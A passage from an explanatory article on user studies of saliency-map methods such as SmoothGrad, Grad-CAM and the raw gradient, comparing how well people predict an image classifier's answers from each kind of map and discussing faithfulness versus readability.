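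The table shows the average percent accuracy of people's predictions over the three rounds. One control group saw maps of what generally catches the eye in an image, which do not depend on the network.

| Map shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Raw gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
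| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested. It was the only one that did significantly better than no map on both the husky and the leaf tasks, although Grad-CAM did much better than SmoothGrad on huskies. SmoothGrad scored 8.4 points higher than the raw gradient on huskies, the same on leaves and 4.4 points lower on foxes, where none of the maps helped significantly.

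SmoothGrad's 8.4-point lead over the raw gradient could be due to chance. Colin and colleagues report tests comparing each method with no map, but not with the other methods. On huskies, Integrated Gradients scored 9.5 points higher than no map, which was not a significant difference. With groups of about the same size, SmoothGrad's smaller lead would probably not be significant either.

SmoothGrad's lead shrank as people saw more examples. After five husky and wolf examples, people with SmoothGrad maps predicted 68.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 53.9% for people with raw gradient maps. By the third round, the scores were 78.0% and 73.3%. The raw gradient maps apparently contained much of the same information about the background, but people needed more examples to find it. If so, averaging made the maps easier to learn from without necessarily making them more faithful.

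The fox task shows a limit of saliency maps that noise averaging can't remove. A map can show that the network used a fox's ears, but not whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

Samuel and colleagues also tested whether people could pick out the map for an image's correct class from maps for the network's top four classes. Random guessing would give 25%. People chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM and 31.7% with the raw gradient. Their accuracy with SmoothGrad was lower than with the raw gradient but higher than the 23.7% with FullGrad. If SmoothGrad made the maps look clearer, that did not help people tell the classes apart.

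Results with other saliency methods are just as mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps can improve performance but also often have no effect or make it worse. They usually helped people judge the AI only where its prediction was wrong, and judge the image only where the prediction was right. A result for SmoothGrad on one task may therefore be weak evidence of its value on another.

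### A faithful map that nobody can read

The best argument for noise averaging may be that an explanation has to be understood to be useful. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of listing all of a network's parameters. The list would be completely faithful and enough to predict the network's answers, but no person could use it. The raw gradient may have a milder form of the same problem. Even if every speck is correct, people can't combine so many of them into a rule. They could learn more from a less exact map that shows the network relying on the snow.

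Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they warn that a clear but unfaithful explanation can mislead people. In their experiment, the unrelated maps lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on huskies and foxes but raised it slightly on leaves.

The results only partly support the idea that simpler maps are more useful. On the husky task, maps that compressed into smaller files, a rough measure of simplicity, were more useful, but on the leaf task there was no clear relationship. People also learned as much from raw gradient maps of leaves as from SmoothGrad maps, so speckle doesn't always hinder learning.

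Faithfulness scores from a deletion test predicted usefulness no better, and the correlation was, if anything, slightly negative. Because of this result, Colin and colleagues warn against developing methods to improve such scores. But deletion tests have biases, so a weak correlation with them doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant to users.

The blurred-gradient control suggested earlier for ROAR would also work with people. If another group learned to predict the network from blurred raw gradient maps as quickly as the SmoothGrad group did, SmoothGrad's advantage on the husky task would come from its maps being easier to read, not from extra information about the network.
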